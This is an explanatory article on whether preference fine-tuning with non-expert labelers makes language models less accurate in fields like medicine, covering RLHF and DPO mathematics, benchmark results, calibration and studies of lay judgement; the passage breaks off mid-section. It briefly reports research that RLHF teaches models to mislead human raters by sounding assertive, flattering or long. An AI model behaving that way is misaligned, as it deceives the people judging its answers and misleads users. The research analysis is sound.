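# Does preference-based fine-tuning make a model less accurate in specialised fields when its labelers are not experts?

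## How human judgements train a language model, and why the labeler's knowledge might matter

Preference-based fine-tuning further trains a language model on human judgements of which of two or more answers is better. AI companies use it, along with other kinds of training, to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. The people who make these judgements, called labelers, are often contractors, and many cannot check an answer about medicine, law, science or programming. Whether their choices make the finished model less accurate in those fields depends partly on the labelers and partly on the mathematics of training.

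Suppose a patient on simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, asks whether she can also take the antibiotic clarithromycin, and the model produces two answers. One, in two sentences, advises against it because the antibiotic blocks the enzyme that clears simvastatin from the body, and the build-up can destroy muscle. It suggests asking the prescriber about pausing the simvastatin or choosing another antibiotic. The other fills half a page under neat headings. It describes what each drug does, argues that a medicine for bacteria should not disturb a medicine for cholesterol, and offers the sensible-sounding precaution of taking the two a few hours apart. The long answer is wrong, and spacing the doses would not make the combination safe. A labeler without medical training who has to choose between them can tell which answer is clearer, warmer and more thorough, but not which is true, so he could reasonably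 pick the long one.

### From a labeler's choice to a changed model

A single choice by a labeler changes almost nothing in a model, but thousands together do change it, as in the case of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from its older model GPT-3. Practice has since grown more elaborate, but Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still treats this recipe as the canonical one.

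In pretraining, the first stage, the model adjusts its parameters to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, so it absorbs both pharmacology and folk pharmacology. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why this is not enough: developers may want a model to recognise a misconception that half the population holds, but not to assert it half the time. Later training has to select which of the learned answers the model gives. In supervised fine-tuning, labelers write example answers and the model trains to imitate them; OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this. The resulting model, called the reference model, answers questions in the expected form but could still give either of the answers about simvastatin.

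Next, the developers collect comparisons. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the roughly 33,000 prompts produced many more comparisons than that. To save money, the company had most comparisons labeled by just one person each. It chose labelers for their ability to recognise and handle sensitive content and for their agreement with OpenAI's own researchers. None of the selection criteria concerned knowledge of a specialised field, though the company generally told labelers to skip items that required expertise they lacked. It also told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when producing training data, and reversed that order only for the final evaluations. Specialists would have cost much more. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on how reliably language models can grade other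 models' answers, puts the rate for oncologists at up to $500 an hour, on tasks that can take several hours each.

From the rankings the developers then train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between those numbers and the labelers' choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

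P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for whether A is true or for who made the choice. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out in *The Expertise Problem* that the standard methods treat all feedback as if it came from one person, so a pharmacist's judgement counts the same as a passer-by's.

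In the last step the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI used some 31,000 prompts at this stage, none of them with human labels. Without a brake, the model could drift into strange text on which the reward model is no longer a reliable guide, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the reference model. They maximise the expected reward minus β times the distance moved (they measure the distance as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). Rafailov and colleagues show that the ideal solution has a simple form:

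new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

β sets the price of leaving the reference model. When β is large, the old probabilities dominate and tuning changes little. When β is small, slight differences in reward become large differences in how often the model gives an answer.

In an invented example, the reference model gives the correct simvastatin answer 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%, but seven in ten labelers prefer the wrong one. The Bradley–Terry formula then puts the wrong answer ahead by about 0.85 points of reward. Optimisation raises the wrong answer's share from 20% to 37% when β is 1, to 58% when β is 0.5, and to 99.9% when β is 0.1, so a moderate preference among labelers can become near certainty in the model. If seven in ten had preferred the correct answer, the model with β at 0.1 would almost never give the wrong one, which is why imperfect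 labelers can be good enough.

In real training runs, a reward model does not learn the vote on each question as exactly as in this ideal solution. It generalises from some prompts to others, which limits what OpenAI's rule about skipping can achieve. Even if every labeler obeys the rule and skips the drug question, the reward model will still score answers to drug questions during optimisation, using features that labelers favoured elsewhere, in emails, stories and travel advice. (In OpenAI's comparison data, 45.6% of prompts asked for generated text and only 12.4% were open questions.) If labelers favoured neat headings in those texts, headings may well raise the score of a drug answer too. This is an inference from the design that Ouyang and colleagues did not test, but they suspected a similar effect in InstructGPT, which sometimes hedged at length on simple questions. They attributed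 this partly to their instruction that labelers should reward epistemic humility. They suspected that labelers favoured hedged answers as a result, and that the reward model learned the pattern.

Many developers now do without the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the formula for the ideal solution to express the reward as β × log(new probability / old probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. The formula then predicts the labelers' choices from the language model's own probabilities, so developers can train the model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO has the same target as RLHF, and *A Survey of Direct Preference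 Optimization* (2025) notes that it keeps the penalty implicitly, because it measures every probability against the reference model.

Labeling mistakes also affect the model, sometimes more strongly than correct labels do. In DPO, a pair has more influence on the parameters the more strongly the model's current implied reward conflicts with the label. This makes sense when the model is wrong, but it also gives a mistaken label more weight if earlier pairs have already moved the model towards the correct answer.

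It is hard to say how much this stage matters in a current model. Lambert divides the training that follows pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the training signal comes from answers that developers can check, as in mathematics. He regards the preference stage as largely a matter of style, and says the balance of human and AI-generated preferences behind the latest models is unknown. A labeler's ignorance of pharmacology would hardly matter if preference training changed only style, but the labeler makes a single choice between two simvastatin answers that differ in both style and substance.

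### What a labeler's choice stands for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labelers' judgements. The first is extension, in which labelers apply the designers' beliefs and preferences to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them at will. The second is evidence, in which a labeler's judgement is a reason to believe something about the world (is this dose safe?) or about a community (would most people find this offensive?). The third is authority, in which labelers settle how the model should behave because they represent the public, and they need not be right about any independent fact.

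Each role calls for different labelers. For extension, a designer wants labelers who judge as she would. For authority, she needs a random and representative group, so she shouldn't hand-pick specialists. The labeler's knowledge matters most when the judgement serves as evidence of a fact, because that knowledge is the whole reason to rely on the judgement. A layman's verdict on a drug interaction gives little reason to believe anything about the interaction, however careful or typical of the public he is. Coyne accordingly holds that developers should give priority to labelers with relevant expertise when the judgement is difficult, and may exclude the rest. His example of a task where judgements serve as evidence is checking whether a model has a medication dosage right.

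Coyne classes InstructGPT under extension, which fits OpenAI's practice of screening labelers for agreement with its researchers. But if the researchers cannot assess drug interactions either, the labels will reflect their ignorance even when a labeler reproduces their judgement faithfully. Agreement among the labelers is not much more reassuring. Coyne considers it a fitting check when labelers supply evidence about facts, because convergence suggests a real standard. In the simvastatin case, however, they might all choose the long answer simply because they can all see the headings.

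He proposes splitting up the judgement so that, for example, one set of people judges tone and another judges factual accuracy. This seems right for specialised fields, because with a single overall preference, the labeler's competent opinion about layout goes into the reward as though it were also an opinion about the drug.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about non-expert labelers can now take the form of an argument.

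1. Non-experts misjudge specialised answers, and prefer a wrong answer to a right one often enough to matter.
2. Their errors are shared, so that most of them err in the same direction.
3. Training exploits the errors, by making more frequent whatever kind of answer draws undeserved approval.
4. The tuned model ends up less accurate.

The last of these is strictly a conclusion, but it needs evidence of its own, because the other three could all hold without it.

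In Daniels-Koch and Freedman's model, expertise varies with both the labeler and the item being judged, so a cardiologist may be an expert labeler for simvastatin and a non-expert one for contract law. A lack of expertise pushes a labeler's choices towards a coin flip, but never makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one. Such random errors add noise and expense, but largely average out over many comparisons. The argument that non-expert labelers make a model less accurate therefore depends on their tending to favour the same wrong answer, as the seven in ten did above. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found systematic inconsistency, biased in one direction, in two RLHF datasets, but they were concerned with judgements of harm and value, so the finding applies to pharmacology only by analogy.

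*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of how training can exploit labelers' errors. It separates three quantities: the correctness of an answer, as experts without a time limit would establish it; the rating that an individual labeler gives under time pressure; and the score from a reward model, which imitates such ratings. People overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The reward model inherits these weaknesses, and the language model is trained to raise the reward model's score. If sounding sure about an answer raises that score as much as getting it right, training rewards both equally.

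Training on non-experts' preferences might not reduce accuracy. Correct answers may also tend to be clearer, in which case labelers who judge by clarity alone will raise accuracy without knowing it. Or the penalty may keep the model close enough to the reference model that it seldom replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Whether either happens is an empirical question that can't be settled from the formulas.

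"Less accurate" is also ambiguous. It can mean less accurate than the reference model, before preference-based fine-tuning, or less accurate than the same model would have been after tuning on expert labels. Suppose that the reference model answers 70% of drug questions correctly, that tuning on non-expert choices raises this to 74%, and that tuning on expert choices would have raised it to 80% (invented figures again). Tuning on non-expert labels has then improved the model but left it six points below what expert labels would have achieved. Suppose instead that accuracy drops to 65% whoever does the labeling. Researchers have measured losses after tuning on some benchmarks, but in this example the labelers' lack of knowledge would not be the cause. A before-and-after test therefore cannot show by itself that non-expert labelers made a model less accurate. Showing that requires comparing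 two copies of a single model, tuned in the same way on the same prompts, where only the labelers' knowledge differs.

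## What counts as lost expertise, and how much preference tuning has been measured to cost

Suppose a model answers the simvastatin question correctly before preference-based fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards. It may have lost the fact, or it may retain it but give a different answer when a patient asks in the ordinary way. People call both degradation. They also use the word when a model's answers are as good as before but its confidence no longer shows which ones to trust, and when accuracy stays level although better training would have raised it. Each outcome needs its own test, and few published measurements separate them.

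### Four outcomes and their tests

Erasure means that the model's parameters no longer encode a fact, so no prompt can recover it. It is the most serious of the four outcomes and the hardest to prove. Testers look for it by making the question easier, for instance with few-shot prompting, which puts several solved questions before the new one to show the model what form the answer should take. They give the same prompts to the reference model. If the reference model succeeds and the tuned model fails on every prompt, erasure is the most likely explanation, although an untried prompt might still have worked.

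If one of the prompts succeeds, the tuned model still had the fact but had not expressed it. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case in medicine, using MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test on the standard codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. DeepSeek-V3, a model tuned to follow instructions, scored 54.1% when it had to answer at once. It was then prompted to work down the hierarchy of codes before answering. For procedure 57.95, the replacement of an indwelling urinary catheter, this means recalling the chapter, then the block from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the entry itself. The score rose to 71.7% with no change to the model's parameters.

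Sampling several answers to the same question also helps find unexpressed knowledge, because a model that is wrong once may be right on the next try. Zhang and colleagues asked Kimi-K2.5, another instruction-tuned model, each question three times. All three answers were wrong on 29% of the questions with direct prompting but on only 6% with the hierarchical prompt, so many of the consistent failures were not gaps in knowledge.

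However, sampling alone can miss correct answers that the model can still give. In the ideal solution to the training objective, tuning multiplies each answer's old probability by a positive number, so it can make a correct answer very rare but never impossible. In the simvastatin example with β at 0.1, the correct answer still appears about once in a thousand samples. A tester who drew ten samples would miss it 99 times out of 100 and might conclude that the model had forgotten it.

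Calibration is separate from accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence. To check this, researchers group answers by confidence and plot each group's accuracy as a calibration curve. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) summarises the curve with the expected calibration error, which is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. A model's confidence can have zero calibration error and still not help a doctor decide which answers to check, for example if the model assigns 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time.

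Detecting a missed gain requires comparing two tuned copies of a model, rather than one model before and after tuning. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, did something close to this with Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta. They used an automatic metric that splits each answer into single claims and calculates the share that are true. On 241 instructions that called for facts, ordinary preference tuning raised this share from 38.6% to 41.6%. Tuning the same starting model on pairs selected for factual accuracy raised it to 48.2%, so the ordinary run had missed 6.6 points. The two runs used different prompts as well as different criteria, and software made the judgements in both. The comparison therefore illustrates the test but doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost when human labelers lack expertise.

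### Exam scores before and after tuning

"Alignment tax" is the usual name for a loss of measured capability after alignment training. OpenAI observed it in an early version of InstructGPT, whose scores fell on several public benchmarks after tuning on labelers' preferences. Two of these benchmarks, SQuADv2 and DROP, consist of questions about a passage supplied to the model, so lower scores on them are poor evidence of lost knowledge in medicine or law.

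The company reduced the losses by mixing some pretraining into the reinforcement-learning stage, adding a term to the objective that rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. The regressions shrank on every benchmark. The mixed model even scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the sensible continuation of a short description, though it still scored lower on SQuADv2, DROP and translation. Raising β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, worked less well. The reward dropped considerably, and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered. A likely reason is that the penalty is measured only on answers to the tuning prompts, so it doesn't directly protect abilities that those prompts never use, whereas pretraining text uses a great many abilities.

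Preference tuning mostly improved scores on measures of truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues found small but significant gains for InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, although the smallest model trained with the pretraining mix did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The gain was larger for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the company's announcement of the model, reports that it was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before RLHF but far better afterward. However, OpenAI found that GPT-4's average score on a range of professional and academic exams was nearly the same before and after RLHF.

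These results are consistent with each other if preference tuning mainly changes which of its learned answers a model gives. TruthfulQA tests this because the training data included both the popular saying and the correction, whereas an exam score depends more on whether the data included the fact at all. But an average over many exams can also hide a loss in one field, pharmacology for example, and a gain in another, such as history.

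*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with separate results for each benchmark. It defines forgetting as the reference model's average score on a set of general benchmarks minus the tuned model's. The researchers used DPO to tune two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on HH-RLHF, an older public dataset in which people compared answers for helpfulness or for harmlessness, with about 43,000 comparisons of each kind. They measured the effect on five benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science), HumanEval (programming), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following explicit instructions). The changes, in percentage points, were as follows:

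| Model and preference data | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval | GSM8K | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | −2.6 | −2.1 | −3.7 | −8.6 | −9.9 | −5.4 |
| Llama, harmlessness | −3.1 | −3.8 | −5.5 | −8.3 | −6.4 | −5.4 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | −0.5 | 0.0 | −4.9 | −0.2 | −6.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −3.3 | −2.8 | −1.5 |

MMLU is the closest of these benchmarks to a test of specialised knowledge, and scores on it fell by between half a point and three points. The falls in instruction-following and, for Llama, in mathematics were much larger. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so Qwen's drop of 4.9 points amounts to eight problems. Both models had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so the table shows the effect of a further round of tuning on old data, not the effect of a developer's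 own recipe.

Kim and colleagues call the loss catastrophic forgetting and attribute it to disturbed parameters. But they measure only the difference between two scores, which would be the same if the model still had the knowledge and failed to use it. Some of the knowledge may have survived, since a model that drops nearly nine points in school mathematics but under three on a broad test of knowledge has probably not forgotten how to multiply. It may have picked up habits from the preferred chat answers, such as skipping steps, that hurt it on word problems. Testing the model with few-shot prompts before and after tuning would help to settle this.

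Reinforcement learning does not necessarily reduce a model's knowledge. On direct questions about the medical codes, DeepSeek-R1, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 77.8%, against 54.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Zhang and colleagues found a similar advantage in most of the eight pairs of models they compared. They compared each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model, not a base model fresh from pretraining, and the models in a pair could differ in several stages of training.

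They therefore also ran a controlled experiment. They set aside facts that are common in large text collections but that Qwen3-8B had failed to produce in three attempts. After reinforcement learning on other, rarer facts, the model correctly answered 10.1% of the questions about the facts set aside. Some of that could be luck, since a model that has failed three times may succeed on the fourth, but supervised fine-tuning on the same material recovered less than 1%. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can improve access to facts from pretraining when the reward is based on known correct answers. It did not test rewards from people who cannot check the answers.

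### False claims in longer answers

Multiple-choice exams don't measure false details in otherwise sound answers, which matter a great deal to someone reading a half-page reply. Lin and colleagues counted such errors by having Llama-2 70B write short biographies of 183 people at three points in its training and checking each claim.

With five example biographies in its prompt, the untuned model wrote an average of 15.3 true claims and 13.5 false ones per biography. Those averages rose to 21.1 and 26.8 after supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written answers, and to 24.6 and 35.0 after preference tuning with DPO. The average share of true claims in a biography fell from 53.1% to 44.7% and then to 42.3%, so most of the decline came during supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning began. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge, because the number of true claims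 rose at each step, though the number of false claims rose faster.

On the other two test sets, the share of true claims rose by three percentage points for the 241 factual instructions and fell by 1.5 points for FAVA, a set of 141 knowledge-intensive questions. The FAVA figure is an average over answers. If all the claims in that set are pooled instead, the true share rose from 45% to 51% (a calculation from the published averages). The number of false claims per answer rose on all three sets, though only from 25.8 to 26.8 on FAVA. Answers grew longer by 22% for biographies, 64% for the factual instructions and 69% for FAVA. On a general test of instruction-following, GPT-4 preferred the wordier model's answers to its predecessor's 72.9% of the time.

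Whether accuracy fell in this experiment therefore depends on how we measure it. A reader who wants one fact from an answer cares about the share of claims that are true. But a patient who follows all of the advice is exposed to every false claim in it, and the preference-tuned model makes more false claims on all three sets.

Other preferences can push in the opposite direction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, applied RLHF to two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, with comparisons in which the preferred answer was a corrected version of the rejected one. GPT-4 listed the false statements in a model's answer and rewrote it, up to five times, until it found none left. After training on these pairs, the models gave more concise answers, and the share of false statements generally fell:

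| Share of false statements (%) | Biomedicine | Finance | Science | Education | Open domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca before RLHF | 30.9 | 29.0 | 13.2 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| Alpaca after RLHF | 28.3 | 28.7 | 13.8 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| Vicuna before RLHF | 27.8 | 25.3 | 13.8 | 27.6 | 30.3 |
| Vicuna after RLHF | 25.9 | 23.9 | 13.5 | 25.4 | 25.8 |

Results improved by four to five points on general questions based on Wikipedia (the open domain), by about two in biomedicine, and hardly at all in science. Li and colleagues note that RLHF usually concentrates on open-ended subjects and recommend extending it to more fields. A simpler explanation for the small gain in science is that the models made far fewer false statements there to begin with, so there was less to correct. GPT-4 may also have been a poorer judge of science, but the checks against human annotators don't support this, since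 the annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 92.7% of science statements and 92.6% of biomedical ones.

The more serious weakness is that GPT-4 both supplied the preferences used for training and graded the results. A model tuned to GPT-4's preferences will score higher when GPT-4 grades it, even where both models make the same error. The experiment does show that preference tuning is compatible with fewer false statements when the labeler is checking for them.

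### Confidence after tuning

Tuning can leave a model's knowledge intact and still make its confidence misleading, partly because it can turn a moderate preference into near certainty. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports a quick check of a model trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's probabilities at first looked very badly calibrated, but applying a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several independent tasks. This adjustment divides the logarithm of every probability by 2.5 and rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. With only two possible answers, it turns a confidence of 95% into 76%.

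A single temperature setting can correct the model's overconfidence only if tuning exaggerated its confidence in roughly the same proportion everywhere. The adjustment never changes which answer ranks first, so it doesn't require or add any knowledge. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that a temperature can't correct.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the problem as general, citing OpenAI's results on GPT-4 for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when accuracy improves. Some of the causes it lists have nothing to do with what labelers know. Instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer when it appears in the conversation as their own than when the user supplies it. Most benchmarks also give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer.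 A model with a one-in-five chance of guessing right scores 0.2 on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so developers who train for high scores end up training it to guess.

How well calibrated a model appears depends on which kind of confidence is measured. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that, for GPT-4 and the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, the probabilities they stated in words when asked were considerably better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to the answers internally, even after a temperature adjustment. Internal probabilities can also be well calibrated in a specialised field. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that when GPT-4 gave its chosen answers to US medical licensing questions an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were right. At a similar level of confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time. The two models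 differ in much more than their preference tuning, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect, but it does show that an assistant need not be wildly overconfident about medicine.

Tuning also weakens a popular way of detecting a model's uncertainty, which is to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers differ. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, a preprint by an independent researcher, drew ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and found that on 40% of them all ten amounted to the same answer (79% under a looser method of deciding whether two answers are the same). On these questions, a measure based on disagreement did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, because there was no disagreement to measure. The average uncertainty over individual words, which needs only one answer, did a little better.

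To find the stage responsible, Liu followed one model through its training. The base model never gave ten matching answers to a question. After supervised fine-tuning it did so on 1.5% of questions, and after DPO on 4.0%. Another model, tuned by a recipe that combined DPO with rewards for verifiably correct answers, did so on only 0.5%. Qwen3-14B went from 1.0% before any post-training to 28.5% after all of it. Uniformity therefore varies widely with the recipe, and a developer who avoids it has not necessarily used better-informed labelers.

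The sampling test for unexpressed knowledge also needs care because tuned models tend to give uniform answers, so ten identical wrong answers from a tuned model are weaker evidence of ignorance than ten from a base model. Rewording the question may reveal more than repeating it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base Llama 2 with Meta's RLHF-tuned chat version and found the chat version's answers more sensitive to paraphrase. A pharmacist who wants to know how stable a model's answer about clarithromycin is could ask the question in several ways.

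### Rival explanations for the losses

Labelers' ignorance is one possible cause of a fall in accuracy, but the experiments suggest several others, including narrow training data. Open questions made up only a small part of OpenAI's comparisons, and a model whose last stage of training is mostly on other tasks can get worse at reading comprehension, however knowledgeable its labelers are. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into this stage without changing the labelers' choices, which supports this explanation.

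The amount of training also matters. When Kim and colleagues tuned Llama on a random 5% of the helpfulness comparisons, the average loss was 2.1 points, compared with 5.4 for the full set. The model still achieved most of the full set's improvement in predicting held-out preferences. The sample came from the same labelers and presumably contained the same proportion of mistakes, so the extra loss from the full set came from more training on the labelers' choices, whether or not those choices were right.

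To find which comparisons do the most harm, the same researchers then divided the data into fifths by various features and tuned a separate copy of Llama on each fifth. One feature was the reference margin, the difference between the average log-probabilities per token that the reference model assigns to the chosen and rejected answers. Llama lost 0.1 points when tuned on the fifth with the lowest risk score on this feature, and 3.5 points when tuned on the fifth with the highest. Extreme margins in either direction raised the risk, but more so when the reference model already favoured the chosen answer.

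That asymmetry suggests that labelers' mistakes are not the main source of damage. If they were, the most harmful pairs should be those in which the label contradicts a model that is already right, and therefore goes against the model's own preference. Kim and colleagues' explanation for the harm from pairs that match the model's preference is that the model learns little from them while its parameters continue to drift. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model may confidently share a labeler's mistake, and everyday conversations contain few specialised questions for labelers to get wrong.

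The difference in length between the two answers was the other feature that predicted forgetting. DPO compares the probabilities of whole answers, each calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so a large difference in length can dominate the training signal whatever the answers contain. Training on the fifth of the data with the smallest length gaps lowered scores by 0.4 points, and training on the fifth with the largest lowered them by 2.2. The researchers selected 5% of the comparisons by length gap, reference margin and vocabulary overlap with the benchmarks, without considering whether the answers were true or who had labeled them. This reduced Llama's drop in score from training on the helpfulness data to 0.9 points.

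Preference tuning can also make a model less accurate when the preferred texts are the more accurate ones. In a smaller trial with Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues paired biographies written by a version of the model that could look things up, which they marked as chosen, with biographies the model wrote without lookup, which they marked as rejected. On average, 55.4% of claims in the chosen texts were true, against 39.1% in the rejected ones. After supervised fine-tuning on the looked-up biographies and DPO on these pairs, only 23.5% of the tuned model's claims were true, and it wrote about 35 false claims per biography. The researchers think the chosen texts contained facts missing from the model's parameters, so it learned to produce detailed statements on matters it knew nothing about. When they instead used only the model's own texts and chose the more accurate of them, 41.6% of the tuned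 model's claims were true.

This result makes it harder to infer bad labels from a fall in accuracy, because the preferred text was better on average and accuracy still collapsed. The data differed from ordinary preference data, in which both answers usually come from models without access to a reference work. But labelers who favour the most learned answer could cause a similar loss of accuracy, and experts might be especially likely to do so.

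Refusals can change a model's test scores without any change in what it knows. A model that learns to decline risky questions will lose marks on an exam that counts correct answers, but will appear to improve on a count of false claims. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude 2 declined so many of the open-domain questions that they flagged its low rate of false answers there as based on very few valid replies. A tester has to report correct, incorrect and declined answers separately to distinguish refusals from changes in knowledge.

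These causes sometimes depend on what labelers know, most clearly in the case of length. If labelers pick the longer answer because they can't check the content, their lack of knowledge partly explains a large length gap in the data. Lin and colleagues' main experiment was similar, except that the model scored its own answers. It had no more knowledge than when it wrote them, and it tended to reward length and detail. When the scoring system could look up each claim, the tuned model made fewer false ones. This difference may be roughly analogous to the one between non-expert and expert labeling, but software that shares all the gaps of the model it judges is an extreme kind of non-expert, and a human labeler may be better at noticing that something is wrong.

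## What non-experts miss when they judge specialised answers

Someone who knows no pharmacology may still notice that an answer about a drug is wrong. To measure how often labelers notice such errors, researchers could show a labeler a correct and a wrong answer to the same question and estimate the probability that he chooses the correct one. This probability is his competence on that pair. A competence below 50% is worse than guessing. In the invented simvastatin example, seven in ten labelers preferred the wrong answer, so their competence was 30%.

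Competence depends on the question, the time allowed and the tools available, as well as on the person. A labeler with thirty seconds and only the two answers has to go by features like headings and tone. If the answers disagree about whether simvastatin can be taken with clarithromycin, a labeler with five minutes and the simvastatin leaflet, which lists clarithromycin among the drugs not to take with it, would almost certainly choose correctly, even without knowing any pharmacology. But no leaflet covers whether a patient with three chronic illnesses should have an operation, and a labeler might need years of training to weigh what he read about that.

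Researchers often show people one answer at a time and ask whether it is valid. Their results translate into competence if we make an assumption about how a labeler chooses. Suppose he judges each answer separately and picks the one he accepts, or tosses a coin if he accepts both or neither. If he accepts a share a of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones (f is his false positive rate), then

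competence = 1/2 + (a − f)/2

A labeler who accepts 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones therefore has a competence of 60%. Even a labeler who approves nearly everything can be useful, provided they approve correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones. If they approve both at the same rate, their choices carry no information about correctness, and if they approve wrong answers more often, training on their choices favors wrong answers.

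### What a search can and cannot supply

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists so that people could not easily find the answers with a search engine. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after an adjustment for flaws they later identified. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than half an hour on average. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

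A labeler usually chooses between two answers rather than four. We can roughly convert the four-option scores by assuming that each person either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Under that assumption, someone who scores 34% knows 12% of the answers, and someone who scores 65% knows 53%. Given the correct answer and one wrong one, the non-experts would then choose correctly 56% of the time and the experts 77%. People also have partial knowledge and misconceptions, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

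Half an hour of searching helped the non-experts very little on GPQA questions, and even the experts were often wrong. But GPQA is close to a worst case, because its writers set out to make questions that searching would not answer. GPQA Diamond, the subset of 198 questions that AI companies often report, would exaggerate the gap between experts and non-experts further. It contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly.

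Many questions are much easier to look up, but the labeler still has to do it. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied what people do when they can check an answer with one click. They gave 308 American adults eight two-choice factual questions each. Each question came with a reply from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. The replies included an explanation, links to real web pages, both or neither. Participants could follow the links but had agreed not to search for themselves.

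The questions came from children's books of strange facts, not from a specialised field. But the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so most participants were in the position of non-experts. The last column of the table gives the result of applying the formula above to the published percentages, which also equals the overall share of questions that participants got right.

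| What came with the reply | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The absolute figures mean little because the researchers picked questions on which the wrong answer sounds more plausible. The differences between the rows matter more. Explanations made people accept more correct replies and more wrong ones. The increase was larger for correct replies, so competence rose slightly, but explanations also produced the highest false positive rate. Links were the only addition that made people accept fewer wrong replies.

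The links might have helped more if people had used them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When the reply was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who clicked chose to do so and may have been more careful in general, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the links. Participants averaged between one and one and a half minutes per question, and a labeler who is paid by the task has little reason to spend longer.

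### Lay readers and medical answers

Much of the evidence on specialised fields comes from medicine. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, an online platform where doctors reply. Four practising physicians judged whether each of the model's answers was accurate, with "maybe" as a third option. From these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

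In their main experiment, 96 lay participants each read ten questions with one answer apiece. The answers came from a pool of 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 by HealthTap's doctors, and the participants did not know which was which. They judged whether each answer was valid and rated it on several scales from 1 to 5:

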